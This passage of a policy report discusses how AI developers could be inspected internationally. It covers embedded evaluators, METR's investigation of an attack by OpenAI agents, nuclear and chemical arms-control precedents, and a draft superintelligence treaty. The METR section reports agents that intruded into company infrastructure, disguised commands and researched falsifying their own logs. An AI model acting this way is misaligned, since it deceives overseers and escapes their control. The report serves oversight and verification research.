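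OpenAI also admitted METR and two other research groups, Transluce and Goodfire, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These assignments are useful, but the programme appears much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

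Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with that employee. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work.

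Prior approval is a serious weakness because a worried employee may want to speak without the employer knowing. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his characterisation, and the public evidence does not settle who was right, but the dismissals could discourage others either way. Legal protection for whistleblowers, such as that in California's SB 53, helps most if employees can also reach an authority their employer did not choose.

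Both companies choose their evaluators but do not pay all of them. METR takes no payment for such assessments, though it accepts free use of the companies' models, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will do the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic raises doubts about its financial independence.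 Unpaid evaluators are not fully independent either, since a company can decline to invite them back.

### METR's investigation after the Hugging Face attack

METR's August report is the most detailed public account of an outside inspection after an AI incident. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They agreed with the company to investigate seven questions about the agents' actions, reasoning and cooperation. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier episodes in training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure. The agreement also excluded the quality of the company's safeguards and whether its planned remedies would work.

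At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could easily have missed agents that helped in other ways. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, some of which METR already had. METR then chose 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Inspectors could use the same method elsewhere to test whether a company's records are complete, without relying on the company's assurance.

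The investigators could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. They could read what the agents had done but could not rerun the same situation with a different instruction. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a thorough investigation would need the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews and searches of the training data. METR did speak to nine OpenAI researchers.

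Another problem was that many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. METR therefore relied heavily on AI agents to read them and found that these agents often made mistakes. The reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered some of the agents under investigation. An inspectorate that expected hostile behaviour would need analysis tools from another source.

The agents had also researched ways to falsify their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands that an agent had disguised as something else. METR found only small experiments in tampering, but it could not rule out tampering that left no trace. Developers would need to keep a second set of logs that their agents could not alter.

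OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR stated that, except where noted, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. It also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected its judgment while drafting, though it stands by its findings. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this, but staff might cooperate less willingly.

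### How foreign inspection would differ

An international inspectorate could ask questions that a company would rather leave out of scope, provided its member states had given it that right. It would also have more trouble getting confidential information. Anthropic does not share its model architecture even with METR, and the American government, which briefly withheld finished models from Britain, would be unlikely to give more access to inspectors from a rival state. Inspectors might have to work on the developer's premises and take away only agreed conclusions. They could publish a list of what they were not allowed to examine, as METR does, so that other countries could judge how far to trust the conclusions.

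With public funding, inspectors would not have to please a company, but they would still have to please governments. A country that provided most of the money could threaten to withhold it after an unwelcome report. METR's $71 million suggests that even a small group of specialists is expensive, and an international body would have to compete with AI companies for the same people.

Anyone who receives a dangerous model also has to protect it from theft. METR disclosed in August that thieves had stolen a key that gave access to public models and that attackers had later probed its systems. It believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. A similar theft from an international body could give a criminal or a government a frontier model without safeguards. Testing on the developer's premises avoids creating another copy, but inspectors then depend on the developer's equipment.

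Tests can cause harm wherever they take place. In Anthropic's incidents, a configuration error had given the test environment an internet connection without the company's knowledge. Inspectors should therefore try to reach an outside address from inside the environment before they load the model, and monitor the connection while the test runs. They should also decide in advance who can stop the test, because an escaped agent could spread while officials in two countries consult each other.

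## Who would carry out the inspections

The Stubb–Støre call proposes an institution that could "enable verification", but does not specify who would carry out the inspections. An inspection system also needs someone to write the rules, decide when inspectors may visit, judge whether a country has broken the rules, and respond if it has. Governments have divided these jobs differently for nuclear materials, chemical weapons, missiles and airlines, and proposals for AI borrow from all four.

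### Four models

The IAEA, which dates from 1957, is the model that Altman, Guterres and Støre have all mentioned. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and declare their nuclear material to the agency. Its inspectors check the declarations regularly and can request a special inspection if they suspect that something is missing. A board of 35 governments decides whether a country has broken its obligations and can report it to the UN Security Council. The agency carries out about 3,000 checks a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

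The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 100 inspectors, who visit commercial chemical plants as well as military sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, with as little as 12 hours' notice. The accused country cannot veto the inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote to stop it. The country can restrict what inspectors see in order to protect unrelated secrets, and it can keep them outside the site for up to four and a half days after they arrive in the country. That delay would be a bigger problem at a data centre than at a chemical plant, because a developer could delete a model in minutes, while traces of chemicals remain in pipes and soil.

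Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other without an international body. For 13 years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk and checked the vehicles that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They could weigh large vehicles and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the factory. Each government judged the other's compliance and could leave the treaty if it was dissatisfied.

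Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a fourth arrangement in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). A new international organisation would certify countries rather than companies. It would set minimum standards for national AI regulation and check that each government enforced them on its own developers. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling AI chips to them.

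Trager and colleagues based this partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that audits how well governments supervise their airlines. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) lists similar bodies for shipping and money laundering, which check whether countries have adopted good regulations and sometimes whether they enforce them. ICAO leaves penalties to its members. In May 2021, for example, the American aviation regulator decided that Mexico's supervision did not meet ICAO's standards, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until September 2023.

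The table compares these models with the draft treaty on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues, whose methods for finding chips appeared earlier.

| Model | Who sets the rules | Who inspects | What triggers a visit | Who judges violations | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Treaty members, plus an agreement between each country and the agency | Agency staff | A regular schedule, or a special request by the agency | A board of 35 governments | Report to the Security Council; sanctions |
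| OPCW | Treaty members | Agency staff | A regular schedule, or a challenge by any member | The executive council and the full membership | Loss of membership rights; referral to the UN |
| INF Treaty | Two governments | Officials of the other country | Agreed quotas, with a permanent presence at one factory in each country | Each government for itself | Talks; withdrawal |
| Certification of countries | Members of a new organisation | Its auditors check governments, which inspect their own companies | Regular audits | The organisation | Loss of certification and trade |
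| Draft superintelligence treaty | The United States and China | Staff of a new technical body, with American and Chinese officials | Continuous monitoring of declared sites, or a challenge that both countries approve | The United States and China, by consensus | Sanctions, sabotage or military force |

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties relied on the two countries' own inspectors 95% of the time, while treaties with more members used an international organisation's inspectors 47% of the time. Large groups of countries cannot easily organise visits to one another, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. An agreement between only the United States and China could therefore use the two countries' own inspectors, as the INF Treaty did, but a wider one would probably need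 its own inspectorate. These figures describe what governments agreed to and do not measure which inspectors caught more cheating.

### What inspectors found and what governments did

Before 1991, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material and reported no serious problems, while Iraq secretly worked on a bomb, partly in other buildings at a site the inspectors visited. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the Security Council gave them much wider access. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared material in more places. An AI inspectorate with access only to declared data centres could miss secret work elsewhere, as the IAEA did in Iraq.

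Inspectors can also be right and still fail to influence a government. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded within two weeks and later found no such programme.

An exiled Iranian opposition group exposed two secret nuclear sites in the country in 2002. The IAEA then inspected Iran, found it in violation and reported it to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. The sanctions led to the 2015 nuclear agreement, in which Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) uses the case to show how much an agreement depends on domestic politics. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but Trump withdrew the United States from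 the agreement in 2018 and restored American sanctions.

Iran later exceeded the limits and restricted the inspectors' access. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined nine days later, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency. Other governments could conclude that admitting inspectors gives them little protection, which would make AI inspections harder to negotiate.

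The IAEA also missed a suspected reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in September 2007. Syria let inspectors visit the ruins once, in June 2008, but refused later requests. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been an undeclared reactor, and its board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. The report to the Council came almost four years after the bombing, whereas the 30,000-chip project in the earlier example could finish training a model in about three months.

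The OPCW had more success in Syria at first. The country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors verified their removal and destruction. But Syria had not declared everything, and its forces kept using chemical weapons. In 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the international investigation that was identifying those responsible. The OPCW's members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia's support protected it from tougher penalties in the Security Council, as Wasil recounts.

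No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think countries avoid accusing a violator that has a powerful protector. They suggest that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger an AI inspection, so that no government has to make the accusation. But when Kimpson tested a power monitor on a single chip, it raised a false alarm in less than nine hours. An automatic trigger would need far better evidence, or inspectors would spend most of their time on data centres that had broken no rules.

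Powerful countries can avoid scrutiny. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. Russia had already lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council in a 2023 election, but by November 2024 the organisation had not opened an official investigation. That month, at Ukraine's request, it confirmed that samples from the front line contained a banned riot-control agent, but it had no mandate to determine who had used it.

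The factory inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. The United States later accused Russia of developing a missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. The treaty had no independent judge, so neither country could get an authoritative ruling on the accusation.

In nuclear and chemical weapons inspections, the hardest problem was often deciding what to do after inspectors reported. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA or the OPCW would refer its most serious findings to the Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto action. Any penalty for one of them would probably have to come from the other, which could, for instance, impose export controls or stop restraining its own AI development. Neither country would need a vote to do this, but each would have to rely on its own judgment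 of the evidence.

### Where the nuclear comparison works and where it fails

Nuclear weapons and frontier AI both depend on scarce physical inputs. Only large plants can produce much enriched uranium or plutonium, and only a few firms can make advanced AI chips. The IAEA compares the nuclear material a plant should have with what inspectors measure, but powders and liquids are hard to measure exactly. Chips are in some ways easier to account for because they are separate objects with serial numbers. If a data centre had 20,000 chips in January, then received 5,000 and removed 1,000, inspectors should find 24,000 in December, and the owner would have to explain any shortfall.

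The comparison with nuclear inspections is weaker when it comes to setting a threshold. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and this amount changes little from year to year. But the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls by a factor of three every year.

Software is also easy to copy. An inventory can reveal a theft of plutonium because some of it will be missing, but it cannot reveal that someone has copied a model's weights, because the original stays in place. Inspectors can watch a country dismantle a warhead, but watching a developer delete a model does not assure them that no other copy exists.

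Private companies own most frontier models and AI chips, and a treaty between governments does not directly bind those companies, so each country would need a law giving inspectors access. The OPCW is a better precedent for this than the IAEA's work in state nuclear programmes, because members of the Chemical Weapons Convention pass laws that open private plants to OPCW inspectors.

AI also has many more civilian uses than nuclear technology. Inspectors can measure how highly a country has enriched its uranium, and a power station usually needs much less enrichment than a bomb. But the same AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which is harder than detecting a banned substance.

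The NPT also exempts the countries that matter most for AI. It lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep nuclear weapons, and the IAEA inspects civilian sites in those countries only under voluntary arrangements. An AI inspectorate would exist mainly to inspect the leading powers. The INF Treaty is therefore better evidence than the IAEA that a superpower will admit foreign inspectors, although it covered only one class of missiles.

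*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, adds that governments do not agree about the dangers of AI the way they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Some of the researchers it covers expect several overlapping institutions to govern AI instead of a single agency. For example, one could assess the science, another could set standards, and a third could inspect chips.

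### Krawec's review of the IAEA's tools

An AI agreement could use some of the IAEA's methods without copying the agency. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate national nuclear programmes and looks for an AI equivalent of each, for both model development and compute. It considers how technically difficult each equivalent would be, whether countries would have to cooperate, who would support it and how soon it could start.

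Krawec thinks a public database of AI developments is highly feasible. The IAEA's software collects news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day and labels them by country and facility. Analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the results. A similar database for AI could cover model releases, patents, incidents and chip shipments. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or developer.

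She rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible. Countries can send the IAEA more information than their agreements require, such as data on trade in uranium ore concentrate, and can report more often. AI developers could similarly publish more about their compute use, safety tests and outside audits. They might do so to discourage stricter laws, but a company could stop reporting when the information became embarrassing.

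The least feasible of the three is a complete hardware inventory for each data centre, including chips, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. Operators could make such a list now, but Krawec gives it a low rating because it would require a central authority with the power to demand it, and none exists. The authority could keep the inventories confidential, as the IAEA does with countries' declarations.

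These ratings reflect how easily someone could introduce a tool, not how much it would reveal. A public database could not have revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over the German website while company officials kept quiet about it. An inventory could reveal missing chips. The IAEA gains confidence mainly by comparing countries' declarations with its own inspections and outside information. An AI database would likewise be much more useful if inspectors could check it against confidential inventories. Krawec recommends starting with an international research programme on verification, perhaps within the OECD's Global Partnership on AI, before governments create a treaty organisation.

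### The draft treaty on superintelligence

In 2025, Scher and colleagues drafted a complete design for an AI treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence with current methods. Their treaty would ban countries from developing superintelligence until they knew how to do so safely, which could take decades.

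The United States and China would form an Executive Council and could later admit other members. The council would need consensus to approve anything. A technical body would keep the register of chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. Any council member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the technical body's director-general could change a limit immediately, but the change would last only 30 days unless the council approved it.

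The limits on training are strict:

- Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. This is a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and less than the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.
- Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer would have to show the technical body its code and data and use only approved techniques.
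- Training below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.
- For models that already existed, further training above 10²³ FLOP would be illegal, but people could still use the models.

Countries would have 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility. The deadline looks unrealistic, since Scher and colleagues themselves expect the search for the smallest clusters to take two years. They chose 16 because that many chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Large data centres could stay where they were, and owners of small clusters could use their relocated chips remotely. If inspectors could not establish what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

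Inspectors would monitor declared sites continuously. If the council suspected a secret site, it could order a challenge inspection, and the country would have to provide access within 24 hours. That might be soon enough for a small site, since 1,000 hidden chips would take 29 days to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP at the rate used earlier, but 30,000 chips would take only about 23 hours. A single run of that size would not necessarily produce a dangerous model, because the limit includes a safety margin.

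The council's voting rule is a more serious weakness. The United States and China would both have to approve a challenge inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accused country no such veto. Excluding the accused country from the vote would not work in a council of two, because the accuser would then decide alone. A larger council could solve this, but Scher and colleagues prefer a small one that can change the rules quickly. They rely on both countries' intelligence services to make up for missed inspections.

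The treaty would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make cheating easier, such as work on more efficient training methods, training across many small sites, and better AI chips. Countries would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing the banned research. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work, and be based inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, which makes some monitoring practical. But they admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers could develop a new approach that is much harder to detect.

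If one country accused another of a violation, the accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The council could then demand more monitoring, require the country to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres, even in countries that never joined. Any member with credible evidence could take these actions without waiting for the council, though it would have to explain itself publicly and stop once the threat was gone. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its larger clusters.

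Scher and colleagues justify the use of force by citing the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article applies when an armed attack occurs, so it would be hard to use it to justify attacking a data centre that had harmed nobody. Members would promise not to retaliate against legitimate Protective Actions, but a country outside the treaty would not. If the target was a nuclear power or its ally, a strike could start a war far more dangerous than most AI incidents. Since the council decides by consensus, it could not condemn an unjustified American or Chinese strike unless the attacker agreed.

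Scher and colleagues acknowledge several other drawbacks. The world would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and companies and investors would lose money. Inspections could expose secrets, and governments could misuse their new powers over chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who thinks the probability is far lower, or that nobody can estimate it, would find decades of restrictions hard to justify.

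Progress since 2025 may have made the design less adequate. The draft mainly controls training, because its authors did not think the models of the time could greatly speed up AI research. They warned that if that changed, inspectors would also have to monitor how people used the models. Amodei now says that AI is increasingly helping to build its successors. Monitoring use would be much more intrusive, because inspectors would need to know what the models were working on as well as whether the chips were training a new one.

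The United States and China could build up to such a treaty in stages. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with joint declarations, then adding secure communication channels and confidential yearly reports on advanced systems, and testing inspections before agreeing to binding limits. The two governments agreed to an incident channel in September 2026, which would fit among the early steps, but they have not committed to the later ones.

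### Sovereignty, abuse and participation

Even countries that accept inspections reserve the right to refuse them. The 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the president to deny an inspection that might threaten national security. A similar exception for AI could cover the sites a rival most wants to see.

Certification would intrude less on sovereignty, because each government would inspect its own companies. But the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law for an auditor to assess, and it has most of the world's AI compute. If the certifying body denied the United States certification, other members would have to refuse products from most of the leading developers. They might enforce that penalty against a small country, but the threat would be much less believable against the United States. Certification would also do little about secret military projects.

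The superintelligence treaty could be abused partly because it concentrates power. The United States and China could set limits for everyone, while other countries could only recommend changes. A government could also use the monitoring of researchers to persecute its critics. Scher and colleagues propose narrow powers, protection for whistleblowers and asylum for those in danger. They also argue that an AI race could give even more power to the company or government that built superintelligence first. But this comparison depends on whether superintelligence is likely soon and whether anyone could control it.

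An inspectorate might also struggle to find independent experts. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, whereas senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The OPCW also limits most staff to seven years, so it loses experienced people. An AI agency that borrowed staff from the companies would have conflicts of interest, and developers could more easily mislead inspectors who lacked recent experience.

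Getting every country to join would be hard. India, Israel and Pakistan acquired nuclear weapons without ever joining the NPT, and North Korea joined but later left. The superintelligence treaty would offer members access to chips and deny it to outsiders, which would give countries that cannot make their own a strong incentive to join. Taiwan is a different problem, because TSMC makes most advanced chips there but many governments do not recognise the island as a state. The IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an arrangement that includes the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

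Countries could start cooperating without a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, sets common standards, and its members review one another's compliance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal to coordinate oversight of compute in the same way, for example by checking that each government requires cloud companies to identify their customers. Middle powers could set up such a system among themselves, but they would have no right to inspect an American or Chinese developer.

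China and the United States also disagree about where an international body should sit. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which Chinese institutions wrote with some foreign contributors, calls for a system centred on the UN. China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, so a UN-centred plan that satisfied China could lose US support.

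### The UN's new bodies and the US–China channel

The UN already has two bodies for AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. Its job is to assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and to publish a yearly summary that informs policy without prescribing it. It can also publish shorter briefs, such as the one on loss of control published on the day of the Stubb–Støre call. The United States opposed the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026 and called the panel an overreach.

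The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies, researchers and others discuss international cooperation, and where the panel presents its findings. The General Assembly planned the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither body carries out inspections, and neither can set binding limits, impose penalties or make a company or government hand over information. They could help governments agree on what inspectors should look for, but the inspections would need a separate mandate.

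In September 2026, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presented proposals by an American and a Chinese expert that would not depend on the UN. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure, according to the Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a ban on letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons, a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. The two governments could adopt these rules without admitting inspectors, but each would then have little way to check the other's military systems.

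The incident channel that the US and China have since agreed to set up will need its own staff and rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share with each other. Triolo thinks the technical staff could work in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies.
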